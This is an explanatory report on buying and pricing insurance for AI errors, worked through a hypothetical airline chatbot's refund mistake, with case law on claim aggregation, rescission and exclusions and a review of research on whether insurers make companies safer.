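### What underwriters ask and how an audit helps

An underwriter needs to know what the company's AI does, how much damage it could cause and how quickly someone would notice. Trout and colleagues recommend asking about the system's safeguards, staff's understanding of AI and the company's governance. Insurance Business' *How agentic AI raises fresh underwriting challenges in cyber insurance* reports that insurers are also watching how much access AI agents have and what safeguards apply before the agents act.

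The airline should first list its AI systems, including AI features that vendors have added to ordinary office software. For each system, it should record what data the system can reach and what the system can do without human approval. AXA XL's report, as Hinton describes it, also recommends keeping prompts, responses and records of the tools each system used, because ordinary computer logs may not be enough to reconstruct an AI error.

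Underwriters can find some of the information they need in an audit report. Trout and colleagues advise insurers to consider which standards a company has been audited against and to use existing audit reports to decide faster. They also recommend performance evaluations and adversarial testing. But insurers' requirements vary, and Big "I" said Testudo would not require "invasive, time-consuming audits".

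The airline should send the whole report, including the scope and any unresolved findings, and describe the results precisely. If it relied on a test from before the December update and wrote "our error rate is below 0.1%" on an application later that month, the statement would be false. It could safely write that an auditor found no errors in 3,000 conversations with a named version on stated dates, and that the vendor has since updated the model.

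### How a wrong answer can void the policy

If a company gives a false answer that affects the insurer's decision, the insurer may be able to rescind the policy, which means treating it as if it had never existed. The insurer normally returns the premium and pays no claims, even those unrelated to the false answer. The rules differ between jurisdictions. In Britain, the remedy for an innocent or careless mistake by a business depends on what the insurer would have done if it had known the truth.

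*Travelers v. International Control Services*, a case in a federal court in Illinois, concerned multi-factor authentication, a common security control that requires users to prove their identity in a second way, such as with a code from a phone. International Control Services, an electronics manufacturer, said that it used this control when it applied for cyber insurance in 2022. Travelers issued the policy, and the company suffered a ransomware attack that May.

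Travelers alleged that the manufacturer had used this control only for its firewall, not for its servers or other systems. In July Travelers asked the court to rescind the policy, and in August the two sides agreed to rescind it, which left the manufacturer without cover for the attack. Because they agreed, the court never decided whether the answer was false or important enough to justify rescission.

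Applications for AI cover may contain questions that are just as easy to answer wrongly. An insurer might ask, "Do you test every model update before release?" The airline's risk manager could find the written rule requiring this and tick "yes", unaware that staff had skipped the last retest. To answer accurately, the manager would say that the rule exists and how many recent updates staff tested, and could add that the provider may change the model without notice.

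The engineers who run the assistant should therefore check the answers before a senior manager signs, and the vendor should confirm in writing anything only it knows. As the lawyers in National Law Review point out, AI changes so fast that even a careful answer may be out of date before the next renewal. The airline should keep the evidence for each answer and ask which later changes it has to report.

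### Evidence from past claims

Buyers have little public evidence about how insurers treat AI claims. Carrier Management reports that there is relatively little historical data on AI losses, and many insurance disputes end in private settlements. Alana McMullin, an insurance disputes lawyer, said in July that there was no leading case yet on how courts would interpret the new exclusions (Insurance Journal, 2026). She expects the first major disputes to involve E&O and directors' and officers' policies.

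However, the same article cites a Gallagher study that found a 137% increase in AI lawsuits against companies from 2024 to 2025. The figure doesn't show how many of these companies had insurance or whether their insurers paid.

### Questions to put to the broker

The airline should put its questions in writing and attach a one-page description of the refund error, including the 45 days, the 6,000 customers and the $3.6 million. A broker's opinion doesn't normally bind the insurer, so the broker should get the insurer's own written answers. If an answer is important, the airline should ask for an endorsement that adds it to the policy.

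- Which of our policies would cover this error, and under which clauses?
- Does any policy, including the excess layers, exclude or limit AI losses? Please give the form numbers and edition dates.
- Does our professional liability policy cover advice from a customer-service assistant, including one that a vendor supplies?
- Would the insurer treat our payments to customers as damages or as returned fares?
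- Are we covered if the model provider's update caused the error, and who has to prove the cause?
- Would the 6,000 losses count as one claim or many, and how many retentions would we pay?
- Does our cyber policy require an attacker, malicious intent or unauthorised access?
- Would any policy cover our own loss if an AI agent used valid access to pay the wrong people?
- Is there a sub-limit for AI losses, and do legal fees count towards it?
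- Which tests, records and safeguards must we maintain, and could one missed test cost us our cover?
- Must we report model updates, new uses of AI or new audit findings during the policy year?
- Will the insurer agree not to rescind the policy over an innocent mistake in our application?
- Has the insurer paid or refused any claims under this AI wording, and can it describe them without naming the companies?
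- Does our vendor have insurance that covers wrong answers, and can we see the wording and the limit?

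## Working out what a policy would pay

Once the airline knows the terms of its policy, it can work out what the insurer would pay for the refund error. The $3.6 million that customers lost is less than half the total cost.

| Cost to the airline | $ million | Covered by the policy? |
|---|---|---|
| Compensation for customers | 3.6 | Yes |
| Legal defence | 0.9 | Yes |
| Finding and notifying customers | 0.8 | No |
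| Repairing the system | 0.5 | No |
| Regulator's fine | 1.0 | No |
| Lost business | 2.0 | No |
| Total | 8.8 | 4.5 covered |

The policy has a limit of $5 million, which includes defence costs, and a retention of $250,000. The insurer pays the covered costs minus the retention, up to the limit. Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable*, write this rule as min(max(*S* − *D*, 0), *C*), where *S* is the covered loss, *D* the deductible and *C* the limit. The airline's covered costs are $4.5 million. Subtracting the retention leaves $4.25 million, which is below the limit, so the insurer pays all of it. The airline bears the other $4.55 million, slightly more than half of the total.

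This assumes that the policy treats the 6,000 losses as one claim and doesn't restrict AI losses. Other terms produce very different results.

| Treatment of the error | Insurer pays ($ million) | Airline bears ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| One claim | 4.25 | 4.55 |
| 6,000 claims, each with its own retention | 0 | 8.8 |
| One claim, with a $1 million sub-limit for AI | 1.0 | 7.8 |
| AI exclusion | 0 | 8.8 |

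If each customer has a separate claim and the defence costs are divided equally among them, each claim comes to $600 in compensation plus $150 in legal fees. The $750 total is far below the $250,000 retention.

### One claim or 6,000

The British bank Lloyds TSB had this problem on a larger scale. It had sold people private pensions in place of their employers' schemes, often without the required comparison of costs and benefits. It paid about £125 million on 22,000 claims, according to Mondaq's *Counting Claims After Lloyds TSB*. No claim exceeded £35,000, but the bank's policy had a deductible of £1 million per claim.

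The policy's aggregation clause combined claims that resulted from a "single act or omission (or related series of acts or omissions)". The bank argued that all the claims resulted from its failure to train its sales staff. Two lower courts ruled in its favour, but in 2003 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, unanimously ruled for the insurer, which paid nothing. CMS's *House of Lords overturn Court of Appeal decision on aggregation* explains that the judges found that each claim arose from a separate breach of the rules.

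The airline's insurer could likewise argue that the airline owes each customer money because of a wrong answer in that customer's conversation, so the faulty update and the skipped retest are only background.

A class action might not turn the losses into one claim either. In *Western Heritage Insurance Company v. Asphalt Wizards* (Gruender, 2015), a parking-lot repair business had sent more than 44,000 advertisements by fax. The recipients sought $500 per fax in a class action, and the business's insurance policy had a $1,000 deductible per claim. The US appeals court held that the class action was not a single claim, because the deductible applied to damages sustained by "one person or organization". Legal expenses also counted towards the deductible, but even with them, the total for one fax could not reach $1,000. The insurer therefore didn't have to pay any damages.

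But the insurer had a duty to defend the business, and the law firm it hired had done so for years. If the airline's policy contains a similar duty, its insurer may have to pay for lawyers even if it owes nothing towards compensation.

Aggregation can also work against the policyholder. In *AIG Europe Limited v Woodman and others* (Toulson, 2017), 214 investors in two holiday resorts claimed over £10 million from their developer's solicitors. The solicitors' policy had a limit of £3 million per claim, so this time the insurer wanted to combine the claims. The aggregation clause covered similar acts or omissions "in a series of related matters or transactions". The UK Supreme Court held that the transactions had to fit together in some way, and that similarity alone was not enough. Investments in the same resort fitted together because they financed one project and the investors shared a trust.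 On the facts before the court, investments in different resorts did not, so there were two claims and up to £6 million of cover.

It's hard to predict how a court would apply such a clause to a model fault. The airline's customers bought separate tickets for unrelated trips, which suggests separate claims. But they all used the same faulty version of the assistant, which resembles a company giving many customers the same misleading document. Toulson notes that two judges in the Lloyds TSB case differed on that situation. Lord Hobhouse would have combined the claims, while Lord Hoffmann required acts that together caused each claim. A chatbot case is harder still, because the model writes a new answer each time, so two customers can get different wrong answers from the same cause.

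Trout and colleagues point out that courts traditionally decide whether losses count as one event by looking at how close together they were in time and place, which doesn't work well for digital faults. Even physical events can be hard to count. Billions of dollars depended on whether the attacks on the Twin Towers were one event or two. Trout and colleagues suggest that the policy should specify what unites the losses, for example whether similar invented answers that stem from one bad dataset count as a single loss.

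The airline could ask for a clause that combines all claims arising from the same model version, change of instructions or faulty source document. It would then need logs that link each wrong answer to that cause. If the insurer won't agree to such specific wording, the airline could ask for "one originating cause", which is usually broader than "one event".

Before it asks, the airline should consider whether it is more likely to cause many small losses or a few large ones. Suppose the assistant instead misled ten corporate customers, who lost $2 million each, and the policy had a separate $5 million limit for each claim. The insurer would pay $17.5 million if the losses counted as ten claims, but only $5 million if they counted as one. If the airline has several layers of insurance, its insurers may also disagree. Mondaq explains that the first insurer may want to combine claims to cap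 its payment, while the insurer above it wants to keep them separate so that they never reach its layer.

### Legal fees that use up the limit

In the basic calculation, the airline has $750,000 of its limit left. But if the case takes longer and the defence costs $2 million instead of $0.9 million, the covered costs rise to $5.6 million. Subtracting the retention leaves $5.35 million, which is more than the $5 million limit. The insurer pays $5 million and the airline pays the remaining $350,000. If the limit didn't include defence costs, the insurer would pay the full $5.35 million.

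This matters much more with a sub-limit. Suppose the $1 million AI sub-limit also includes defence costs, and the legal bills arrive before the airline compensates anyone. The airline pays the first $250,000 of those bills as its retention, and the insurer pays the other $650,000. That leaves $350,000 of the sub-limit for compensation, or about $58 per customer.

The sub-limit could be even lower. Salangsang (2026) warns in *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* that a company with $5 million of cyber cover might have only $500,000 for an AI claim. The airline should ask whether it can buy a higher sub-limit and keep defence costs outside it.

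### When compensation looks like a refund

An insurer may refuse to cover a payment that only returns money the company should never have kept. A recent example is the Ninth Circuit's *Tandem Fund II, L.P. v. Scottsdale Insurance Company* (2025). Cuff, a jewellery start-up, took loans from the investment firm Tandem without disclosing that it had lost a critical supply contract. Arbitrators found fraud and awarded damages based on the amount of the loans. Tandem later acquired Cuff's rights under its insurance policy and sued the insurer.

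The US appeals court ruled for the insurer by two votes to one. Under California law, a company can't insure itself against having to return money it wrongfully acquired, even if the payment is labelled "damages" in the award. Otherwise, it could keep the money and leave the insurer with the cost. The dissenting judge argued that Cuff had nothing left to return, so the award compensated Tandem for a loss. The decision is not a binding precedent.

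The airline's insurer could similarly argue that the $600 is part of a fare the airline should have refunded. The airline could reply that its rules entitled it to the full fare, and that it owes the customer money only because of careless advice. Unlike Cuff, the airline didn't commit fraud. But the dissenting judge's argument wouldn't help the airline, because it still has the money. If the insurer won on this point for all 6,000 customers, it would pay only $650,000, the defence costs above the retention.

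A policy's wording can matter as much as the general law. According to Mealey's *Fee Exclusion Bars Professional Liability Coverage, 2nd Circuit Affirms* (2026), another US appeals court held in February that an exclusion for fees barred cover for two class actions over mortgage loan charges. Pillsbury's *U.S. Bank v. Indian Harbor* describes a decision in favor of the insured company. The court read that policy to require a final ruling against the company before the insurer could refuse to cover restitution, so restitution paid in a settlement could still be covered.

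Whether a policy pays can also depend on what the customers ask for. After Hofstra and St. John's universities moved classes online in 2020, students sued over tuition and fees. The universities' insurer refused to defend them because their policies excluded loss related to a "return of funds". In June 2026 a New York appeals court found the refusal premature because the students had also sought other damages that the exclusion might not cover, according to Bloomberg Law's *NY Universities Get a Win on Insurance for Tuition Class Actions* (2026). The universities' own lawyers, in National Law Review's *NY Appeals Court Affirms Universities Owed Broad Defense Coverage* (2026), present the ruling as a win for policyholders generally.

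The airline should therefore record what each customer lost. A customer who paid for a hotel because of the wrong advice has a loss that is clearly not a fare refund. If such costs made up $1.2 million of the $3.6 million and the insurer rejected the rest, it would pay $1.85 million, including defence costs.

### Fines and other uncovered costs

The airline can't necessarily solve the problem of the $1 million fine by buying broader cover, because in some countries the law doesn't allow insurers to pay fines. K&L Gates' *Insurability of Financial Penalties for Personal Data Breaches* (2026) compares four European countries:

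- In Italy, data protection fines are generally uninsurable.
- In Germany, the law is unsettled, but most legal scholars consider such cover void.
- In France, courts have not decided the question for data protection fines. Cover may be arguable if the company was negligent, but not if it broke the rules on purpose.
- In England, there is also no direct ruling on data protection fines, and cover may be possible for unintentional breaches. However, the Financial Conduct Authority prohibits the firms it regulates from insuring against its own fines.

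A fine for misleading customers would probably come from a different regulator, so the airline would need advice on that regulator's penalties. Fines under the EU's AI Act are no more predictable. Gallagher (2025) calls cover for them a patchwork. Many policies cover fines only where they are "insurable as a matter of law", so the company finds out only after the event whether it has cover. The legal costs of responding to the regulator are easier to insure.

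After a cyberattack, cyber policies also cover notification, repair and lost business more consistently than fines, according to Insurance Business' *Cyber fines piling up in EMEA, but insurance may not cover them*. For an error without a breach or outage, the airline would need first-party AI cover instead, and should check whether it pays for bookings lost because customers no longer trust the airline.

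Under its $240,000 liability cap, the vendor would pay for only about half of the repair. Larger suppliers also cap their liability. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026) quotes OpenAI's standard business terms, which limit the company's total liability to what the customer paid in the previous twelve months.

### How long payment can take

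Even if the insurer eventually pays $4.25 million, the airline may need the money long before then. Asphalt Wizards' insurer responded to its request for cover in 2008, but the appeals court did not settle the matter until 2015. The investors in *Woodman* sued the solicitors in 2013, and the Supreme Court's 2017 ruling still left the final decision on cover to a lower court. Emory University moved to remote learning because of COVID-19 and was still seeking $1.2 million in legal and settlement costs from its insurer in June 2026 (Patti, 2026, *Emory Says Insurer Shirked Coverage For COVID Tuition Row*).

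These disputes all reached the courts, so they took longer than most claims. But an AI claim is more likely than most to be disputed, because so much of the policy wording is new. If the airline had to borrow $4.25 million for three years at 8%, it would pay about $1 million in interest. It should arrange enough cash or credit to pay its customers without the insurer's money, but the insurer may not reimburse payments it didn't agree to.

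### Choosing a limit and retention

The airline shouldn't choose its limit from a single example, because the same fault could last 5 days or 180, and each day adds $80,000 in compensation. The table adds rough guesses for defence costs and compares two policies, assuming that both treat all the losses as one claim. Policy A is the one in the worked example, with a $5 million limit and a $250,000 retention. Policy B has a $10 million limit and a $1 million retention.

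| Length of the error | Compensation and defence ($ million) | Airline's share under A ($ million) | Airline's share under B ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 days | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 45 days | 4.5 | 0.25 | 1.0 |
| 90 days | 8.5 | 3.5 | 1.0 |
| 180 days | 16.0 | 11.0 | 6.0 |

Policy B costs the airline up to $750,000 more after a small error but saves it $5 million after the largest one. That is probably a good trade for a company that can easily afford $1 million, because insurance is most valuable for losses that would seriously damage the company.

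The airline also has to compare premiums. If the chances of these four errors in any year are 10%, 2%, 1% and 0.5%, the insurer would pay an average of $185,000 a year under policy A and $195,000 under policy B. The insurer also has to hold money in reserve for bad years, so Xu and colleagues calculate a premium by adding the expected payment, a margin on top of it, and a share of the average payment in the worst 5% of cases. In the airline's worst 5% of years, the average payment is about $3.3 million under A and $3.9 million under B. With a 30% margin and 5% of that average, the premiums are about $404,000 and $449,000, so the airline would pay about $45,000 more a year for policy B.

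The weak point is that nobody knows the probabilities. Xu and colleagues tested their method on simulated customers and records of real coding agents because there are no completed claim histories for AI agents. CSIS notes that false AI content has led to losses ranging from C$812, in Air Canada's case, to many millions of dollars, so insurers have no stable average to base a premium on. The airline should repeat the calculation with probabilities several times higher and lower to see whether it would still choose the same policy.

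To set the retention, the airline should start with the most it could pay from its own funds in a bad year and subtract the costs that no policy covers. After the 45-day error, those costs come to $4.3 million. An airline that could afford only $5 million in total would have $700,000 left for the retention, so policy B would be too risky for it.

The buyer should base the limit on the cost of the largest error it considers plausible, including defence costs. For the 180-day error, it would need a limit of $15 million with a $1 million retention. It should then check whether a sub-limit or an exclusion in a higher layer lowers the real limit.

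### Why insurers keep limits low

A $15 million limit may be available, but a much larger company could struggle to buy enough cover. For an airline with ten times as many conversations, compensation alone would reach $144 million after 180 days, nearly three times the $50 million limit of the largest specialist AI policies.

The main reason is accumulation risk. Suppose an insurer sells policies to 1,000 companies, and each has a 2% chance per year of a $4.25 million claim. If the claims are independent, the insurer expects about 20 a year, costing $85 million in total. It will almost never have more than 40, so it can set aside enough money for a bad year.

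Now suppose all 1,000 companies use the same model, and the 2% is the chance of a fault that affects all of them. The average cost is still $85 million a year. But in 49 years out of 50 the insurer pays nothing, and in the other year it owes $4.25 billion. If it cuts every limit to $1 million, it owes at most $1 billion.

Selling more policies doesn't solve this problem. Xu and colleagues show that as the number of policies grows, the variance of the average payment per policy approaches *q*(1 − *q*)*d*², where *q* is the chance of a shared fault and *d* is the extra amount the insurer expects to pay per policy when it happens. In the example, *q* is 0.02 and *d* is $4.25 million, so the standard deviation levels off at about $595,000 per policy. If the claims were independent, selling 1,000 policies would reduce it to about $19,000.

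Real portfolios fall between these extremes, because companies use different models and the same fault won't harm all of them. Trout and colleagues add that most application developers keep a backup from another provider. A backup helps if a model goes offline, but probably not if it keeps running and gives wrong answers that nobody notices.

The model provider is only one source of accumulation risk. Trout and colleagues mention a security weakness that affected every AI agent on Salesforce's Agentforce platform, and warn that a single court ruling could increase the liability of many companies at once. They say the known security weaknesses have not yet caused a major loss, and that researchers found most of them before anyone exploited them at scale. But insurers can't rely on this record, because they have few models of how large such a loss could be.

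Trout and colleagues believe that companies could buy billions of dollars of AI cover by 2030 if insurers share data on incidents and learn to model these risks. CSIS also wants the US government to prepare to cover the most extreme losses, as it already does for nuclear accidents and terrorism. For now, a company whose largest plausible loss exceeds the limits insurers offer has to keep enough money to pay the rest itself, or reduce the number of customers that one faulty update can reach.

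## Whether insurance makes companies more careful

A large enough policy can help a company survive a bad error, but the company then has less to lose from making one and may be less careful. Economists call this moral hazard. Insurers have ways to counter it, and some scholars argue that insurers can make companies more careful than they would be without insurance.

### Moral hazard in numbers

Suppose a company could spend $60,000 a year on a control, such as a thorough retest after every model update, that would cut its expected liability from $400,000 to $250,000 a year. The company would buy the control if it were uninsured, but not if insurance covered 90% of its losses, unless the insurer lowered the premium in return.

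| If the company buys the control | Uninsured | 90% insured, flat premium | 90% insured, $80,000 credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of the control | $60,000 | $60,000 | $60,000 |
| Company's saving on losses | $150,000 | $15,000 | $15,000 |
| Premium credit | None | None | $80,000 |
| Company's net result | $90,000 gain | $45,000 loss | $35,000 gain |
| Insurer's net result | None | $135,000 gain | $55,000 gain |

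Any credit between $45,000 and $135,000 leaves both sides better off. But the insurer has to know the company uses the control, and checking costs money. The control produces a total gain of $90,000, so a check that costs more than that isn't worth making. For a company with figures a tenth as large, the check would have to cost less than $9,000, which doesn't buy much testing of an AI system.

The airline keeps more of its incentive, because under its policy it bears $4.55 million of the $8.8 million cost of a 45-day error. If retests lowered the yearly chance of such an error from 2% to 1%, they would save the airline an average of $88,000 a year without insurance and $45,500 with it. If the retests cost $60,000, the insured airline would skip them unless its insurer offered a credit of more than $14,500. The retests would save the insurer $42,500, so it could offer a large enough credit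 and still save money.

Neither calculation includes the losses of customers who never claim. If only half of the 6,000 customers claimed, the other half would bear $1.8 million in losses that neither the airline nor its insurer had any financial reason to prevent.

### The case for insurers as private regulators

In *Outsourcing Regulation* (2012), Ben-Shahar and Logue make the best-known case for "regulation by insurance". They argue that insurers often have better information than government regulators and stronger reasons to use it. Once an insurer has collected the premium, every loss it prevents saves it money. If it finds cheap ways to reduce risk, it can charge less than its competitors. Government inspectors see only a small sample of companies and don't pay for the accidents that follow their mistakes.

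The Cato Institute published a shorter version of their article, with examples of how insurers influence safety. The main tools are:

- **Inspection.** Pollution insurers send engineers to examine how landfills are built and how operators dispose of waste. Product liability insurers review designs, quality controls and warnings.
- **Conditions.** An insurer can require a safeguard before it offers cover. Some environmental insurers require companies to follow private codes that are stricter than the law.
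- **Pricing.** Car insurers often give a 20% discount to owners who install LoJack, a hidden device for tracing stolen cars. LoJack also deters thieves from stealing other people's cars. An individual owner has no reason to pay for that benefit, but an insurer with many customers does.
- **Refusal.** An insurer can decline to cover a company at all, which may stop it from operating if the law or a lender requires insurance.
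- **Shared loss data.** Insurers pool their claims records through industry bureaus, so even a small insurer can learn from thousands of accidents.

Insurance pricing leaves companies more choice than a government rule does. A regulator typically requires a safeguard from everyone, including companies for which it is expensive and does little good. An insurer can instead offer a discount based on how much the safeguard reduces risk, and let each company decide whether to adopt it. Insurers also turn vague legal duties into specific instructions. The law might require the airline to take reasonable care, while an insurer could require it to test 300 refund questions before each update.

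Workplace insurance is one of the stronger examples. American employers must insure against injuries to their workers, and insurers adjust many premiums to the employer's accident record. Ben-Shahar and Logue cite evidence that this has made workplaces safer, especially at larger firms. Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, credits insurers' inspectors and engineers with helping to halve injury rates between 1926 and 1945. But machinery and industries also changed in those years, so it's hard to tell how much of the improvement insurers caused.

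### The case against

Critics accept that insurers use these tools but dispute how much they achieve. In the example above, the insurer uses a credit of slightly more than $45,000 to persuade the company to buy a control it would have bought if it were uninsured, so the insurer only corrects a problem that insurance created.

Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz, two of the leading critics, make a similar argument about deductibles. According to Trout's review of the debate, *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), they say a deductible is an absence of insurance. On this view, the airline is careful about the first $250,000 because that part is uninsured. Trout replies that even a small deductible can have a disproportionate effect on behaviour.

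Competition can also discourage insurers from being strict. An insurer that insists on testing a chatbot may lose the customer to one that only sends a questionnaire. If an insurer pays for research into better safeguards, its rivals can use the results for free. Trout adds that an insurer that takes on serious safety work for a policyholder can itself be held liable, for example if it does the work badly.

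The most troubling objection is specific to liability insurance. Because the insurer pays for its policyholder's liability rather than for all the harm the policyholder causes, it can save money by helping the company win lawsuits. Trout cites Shauhin Talesh's finding that insurers covering employment claims mostly coached employers on avoiding lawsuits and focused less on making workplaces fairer. The airline's insurer might similarly recommend a stronger disclaimer under the chat window. If courts accepted it, the insurer would pay fewer claims, but customers would get just as many wrong answers.

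### Car insurance and road deaths

Car insurance is a useful test of moral hazard because American states made it compulsory at different times. Cohen and Dehejia (2003), in *The Effect of Automobile Insurance and Accident Liability Laws on Traffic Fatalities*, examined all 50 states and the District of Columbia from 1970 to 1998. They used the new laws as an "instrument", estimating the effect of insurance only from the changes in cover that the laws caused. Simply comparing insurance with deaths could mislead, because a dangerous year on the roads may persuade more drivers to buy insurance.

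The laws reduced the share of uninsured drivers by 2.4 percentage points, from a base of 12.9%. Each one-point reduction led to about 2% more deaths. In a state with around 1,000 road deaths a year, that is roughly 26 more. The estimate applies to people who bought insurance only because the law required it, and it suggests they then drove less carefully.

This result is uncertain. If each point adds 2%, the laws should have raised deaths by about 5%. But when Cohen and Dehejia compared deaths directly with and without the laws, they found no statistically significant effect in their main estimate. They suggest that people who remained uninsured drove more carefully because they were now breaking the law, which would have offset some of the increase. When they looked only at the years around each law's introduction, insurance still seemed to increase deaths, but the increase could have been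 due to chance.

They also studied "no-fault" laws, which limit accident victims' right to sue the driver responsible, and estimated that these laws increased deaths by about 6%. Earlier studies had disagreed about this, and Trout cites a 2010 RAND review as finding no conclusive evidence that no-fault systems increase accidents.

A driver who becomes careless risks injury, but an airline manager who skips a retest does not. Moral hazard could therefore be stronger in companies, though a company may worry more about its reputation than a driver does.

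Insurers can change drivers' behaviour when they can see it. Trout describes a study by Yizhou Jin and Shoshana Vasserman of American drivers who let their insurer monitor their driving in return for a possible discount. These drivers were already safer than average, and they became 30% safer once monitoring began. They had volunteered, so monitoring might have less effect on drivers who would rather avoid it. Still, as expected from the arithmetic, the drivers took more care when their insurer could observe and reward it.

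### Directors, doctors and electrical goods

Tom Baker and Sean Griffith interviewed people in the directors' and officers' insurance business for a 2006 study. They found that insurers often failed to take steps that could have limited corporate wrongdoing, even though they seem well placed to monitor their customers. These insurers sell large policies to companies that can provide detailed information, and a single shareholder lawsuit can be very expensive. Trout cites the study as an example of regulation by insurance failing. It is a reason to doubt that an insurer would supervise how the airline's board manages AI.

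Anaesthesia is a more encouraging case. In the 1980s, American anaesthetists began the Closed Claims Project, which collected insurers' files on finished malpractice cases to look for common causes. Many of the worst injuries had followed breathing problems that better monitoring could have revealed in time. Trout and colleagues say that the project used this data to develop best practices that helped to reduce deaths sharply and made insurance easier to get. Better monitoring equipment was spreading at the same time, so the project was not the only cause of the improvement.

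Doctors did much of the work in that project. Insurers contributed mainly by opening their files, which let researchers see patterns that no single hospital could have found. If insurers pooled their chatbot claims, they might similarly learn whether wrong refund advice more often follows a model update or comes from an outdated document. Trout and colleagues want insurers to build a shared database of AI incidents for this purpose.

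Insurers played a more direct role in electrical safety. In 1894 they founded Underwriters Laboratories to deal with the new hazards of electricity, and its standards and certificates let buyers recognise safer equipment. Property insurers shared a strong interest in this work because they had to pay for fires whichever manufacturer had made the faulty product.

Underwriters Laboratories tests the same lamp design that customers buy. An AI equivalent would have a harder job because a vendor can change an assistant overnight after the test.

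### What happened in cyber insurance

Cyber insurance is the closest precedent for AI cover. In October 2012, the US Department of Homeland Security held a meeting of experts on how to help the market grow. The department hoped insurers would learn from their claims which security controls worked, offer discounts to companies that used them, and update their requirements every year, much faster than a government could.

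*Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) argues that the cyber insurance market grew but did little to improve security. Insurers relied mainly on questionnaires, which can't show whether a company has set up its controls properly. For example, a company might report that it uses multi-factor authentication but have forgotten to switch it on for some old accounts. Because insurers couldn't measure security well, most based premiums on a company's revenue and industry, so a company that improved its security paid much the same as before.

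Insurers also misjudged the overall risk. In 2019 and 2020, a surge in ransomware claims surprised them, and they doubled or tripled many customers' premiums.

It is still unclear which controls reduce losses the most. According to *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025), insurers often lack good evidence even for common requirements such as firewalls and encryption. Their claims files may not record which safeguards a company had when an attack happened. The lawyers who oversee investigations sometimes prefer not to record this, in case the company's opponents use it in court.

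Without such records, statistics about breaches can be hard to interpret. Schwarcz and Wolff cite a 2025 IBM study in which 13% of companies had suffered a breach of an AI model or application, and 97% of those companies lacked access controls for their AI. Whether this is evidence that access controls prevent breaches depends on how many of the other companies lacked them. If 97% of the others did too, the breach rate would be 13% with or without controls. If only half did, about 22% of companies without controls would have had a breach, compared with about 1% of companies with them. An insurer covers both companies that have had breaches and companies that haven't, so it could find out which case is closer to the truth if it recorded their controls before any breach.

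Defenders of insurers point to multi-factor authentication. Tech Policy Press credits insurers' worries about cyber risk with helping to make it standard. In his 2026 article, Trout writes that insurers now agree on requiring it, along with software that watches individual computers for signs of attack. He adds that insurers have begun scanning customers' systems continuously rather than relying only on a yearly questionnaire.

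These changes show that cyber insurers can influence what companies do, though it took them a long time. The changes don't show how many attacks the requirements prevented. Trout also notes that cyber insurance is profitable, but an insurer can profit by collecting enough in premiums, even if none of its customers becomes safer.

He also argues that even a crude premium makes a company pay more when it takes on more risk, if the premium rises with the company's size or use of AI. This might discourage the airline from using its assistant for every kind of question. But it would give the airline no reason to retest the assistant, because the premium would be the same whether the error rate was 0.4% or 0.04%.

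### Trout's model

In his 2025 paper, Trout tries to explain why insurance makes companies safer in some cases and not in others. His employer sells AI insurance, though he says he finished the research before joining and that the company did not fund it.

The model compares a company's level of care with the efficient level, at which spending another dollar on safety would prevent exactly one more dollar of harm. It has three steps:

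1. Without insurance, a company may already take too little care, for instance because it faces intense competition or its managers are overconfident.
2. Insurance lowers the level of care further through moral hazard.
3. The insurer's efforts, such as inspections and discounts, raise it again.

Insurance makes the company safer overall only if the third effect is larger than the second. If the company was already taking the right amount of care, the insurer has nothing to improve.

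The standard example of insurance making a company more careful is a company that couldn't pay for the harm it might cause. Suppose a start-up has $1 million in assets and a 5% chance each year of causing $10 million of harm. The expected harm is $500,000 a year, but the start-up can lose only what it has, so its own expected loss is $50,000. A $60,000 control that halves the chance would prevent $250,000 of harm on average but save the start-up just $25,000, so it won't buy the control. If it had full insurance priced to match the risk, the control would cut its premium by about $250,000, and the start-up would buy the control. But the premium would be ten times the start-up's own expected loss, so it has little reason to buy this insurance unless the law requires it.

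Trout then asks which kinds of accident leave the most room for insurers to help. He distinguishes accidents that harm a company's customers ("product accidents") from those that harm outsiders, and small, frequent losses from rare ones above $100 million.

| Type of loss | Harm to customers | Harm to outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| Small and frequent | A customer follows an AI model's faulty advice. Least room for insurers to help | A factory regularly leaks small amounts of toxins. Limited room |
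| Very large and rare | A coding agent's bug shuts down a widely used platform. Limited room | An oil rig causes a major spill. Most room |

A company already has a reason to treat its customers well, because they can go elsewhere if it doesn't, but people who live near a leaking factory usually can't punish the company that way. Companies tend to learn from small, frequent losses but may underestimate a disaster they have never experienced.

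Research on pollution insurance partly supports the distinction between small and large risks. Trout found studies in which insurance made frequent, minor pollution worse or only slightly better. For large risks such as oil spills and leaking storage tanks, insurance appeared to make companies safer.

Most errors by customer-facing chatbots belong in the category where Trout expects insurers to achieve least. His example of faulty advice from an AI model closely resembles the airline's refund error. But customers can punish the airline only if they realise what happened, and nobody notices its error for 45 days. Some customers may assume they misread the rules. Trout acknowledges that companies tend to take less care when customers can't judge a product's safety. The airline may therefore have more room to improve than the table suggests.

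Even so, the airline's insurer may not make the effort. Trout reports that insurers give large corporate customers more attention than small ones, and industry insiders told him that policies with limits above about $100 million get a disproportionate share of that attention. The airline's limit is $5 million, and even the largest specialist AI policies stop at about $50 million. Even large policies don't guarantee close supervision, as the example of the directors' and officers' insurers shows.

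Trout's own recommendation is for the leading AI developers. He wants them to insure one another against catastrophes through a mutual, an insurer that its policyholders own, and thinks the law may have to require this cover. His main precedent is nuclear power. In the 1970s, insurers estimated that a serious incident would happen about once in 400 years of a reactor's operation, while a government report estimated once in 20,000 years. The insurers turned out to be much closer, although they had very little data. They also inspected plants and rated their safety. Such a scheme would help an airline with a refund assistant only indirectly, if it made the underlying models more reliable.

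### What to expect from AI policies

AI insurers face a harder version of the problem cyber insurers had. Trout and colleagues say that the length of the tasks AI agents can complete alone is doubling about every four months, so claims from last year's systems may be a poor guide to claims from this year's.

Insurers also see too few claims to judge individual companies. Suppose retests halve the yearly chance of a serious error from 2% to 1%. An airline that retests then has a 95% chance of going five years without such an error, compared with 90% for one that doesn't. An insurer can therefore learn almost nothing from a clean record about which airline is more careful.

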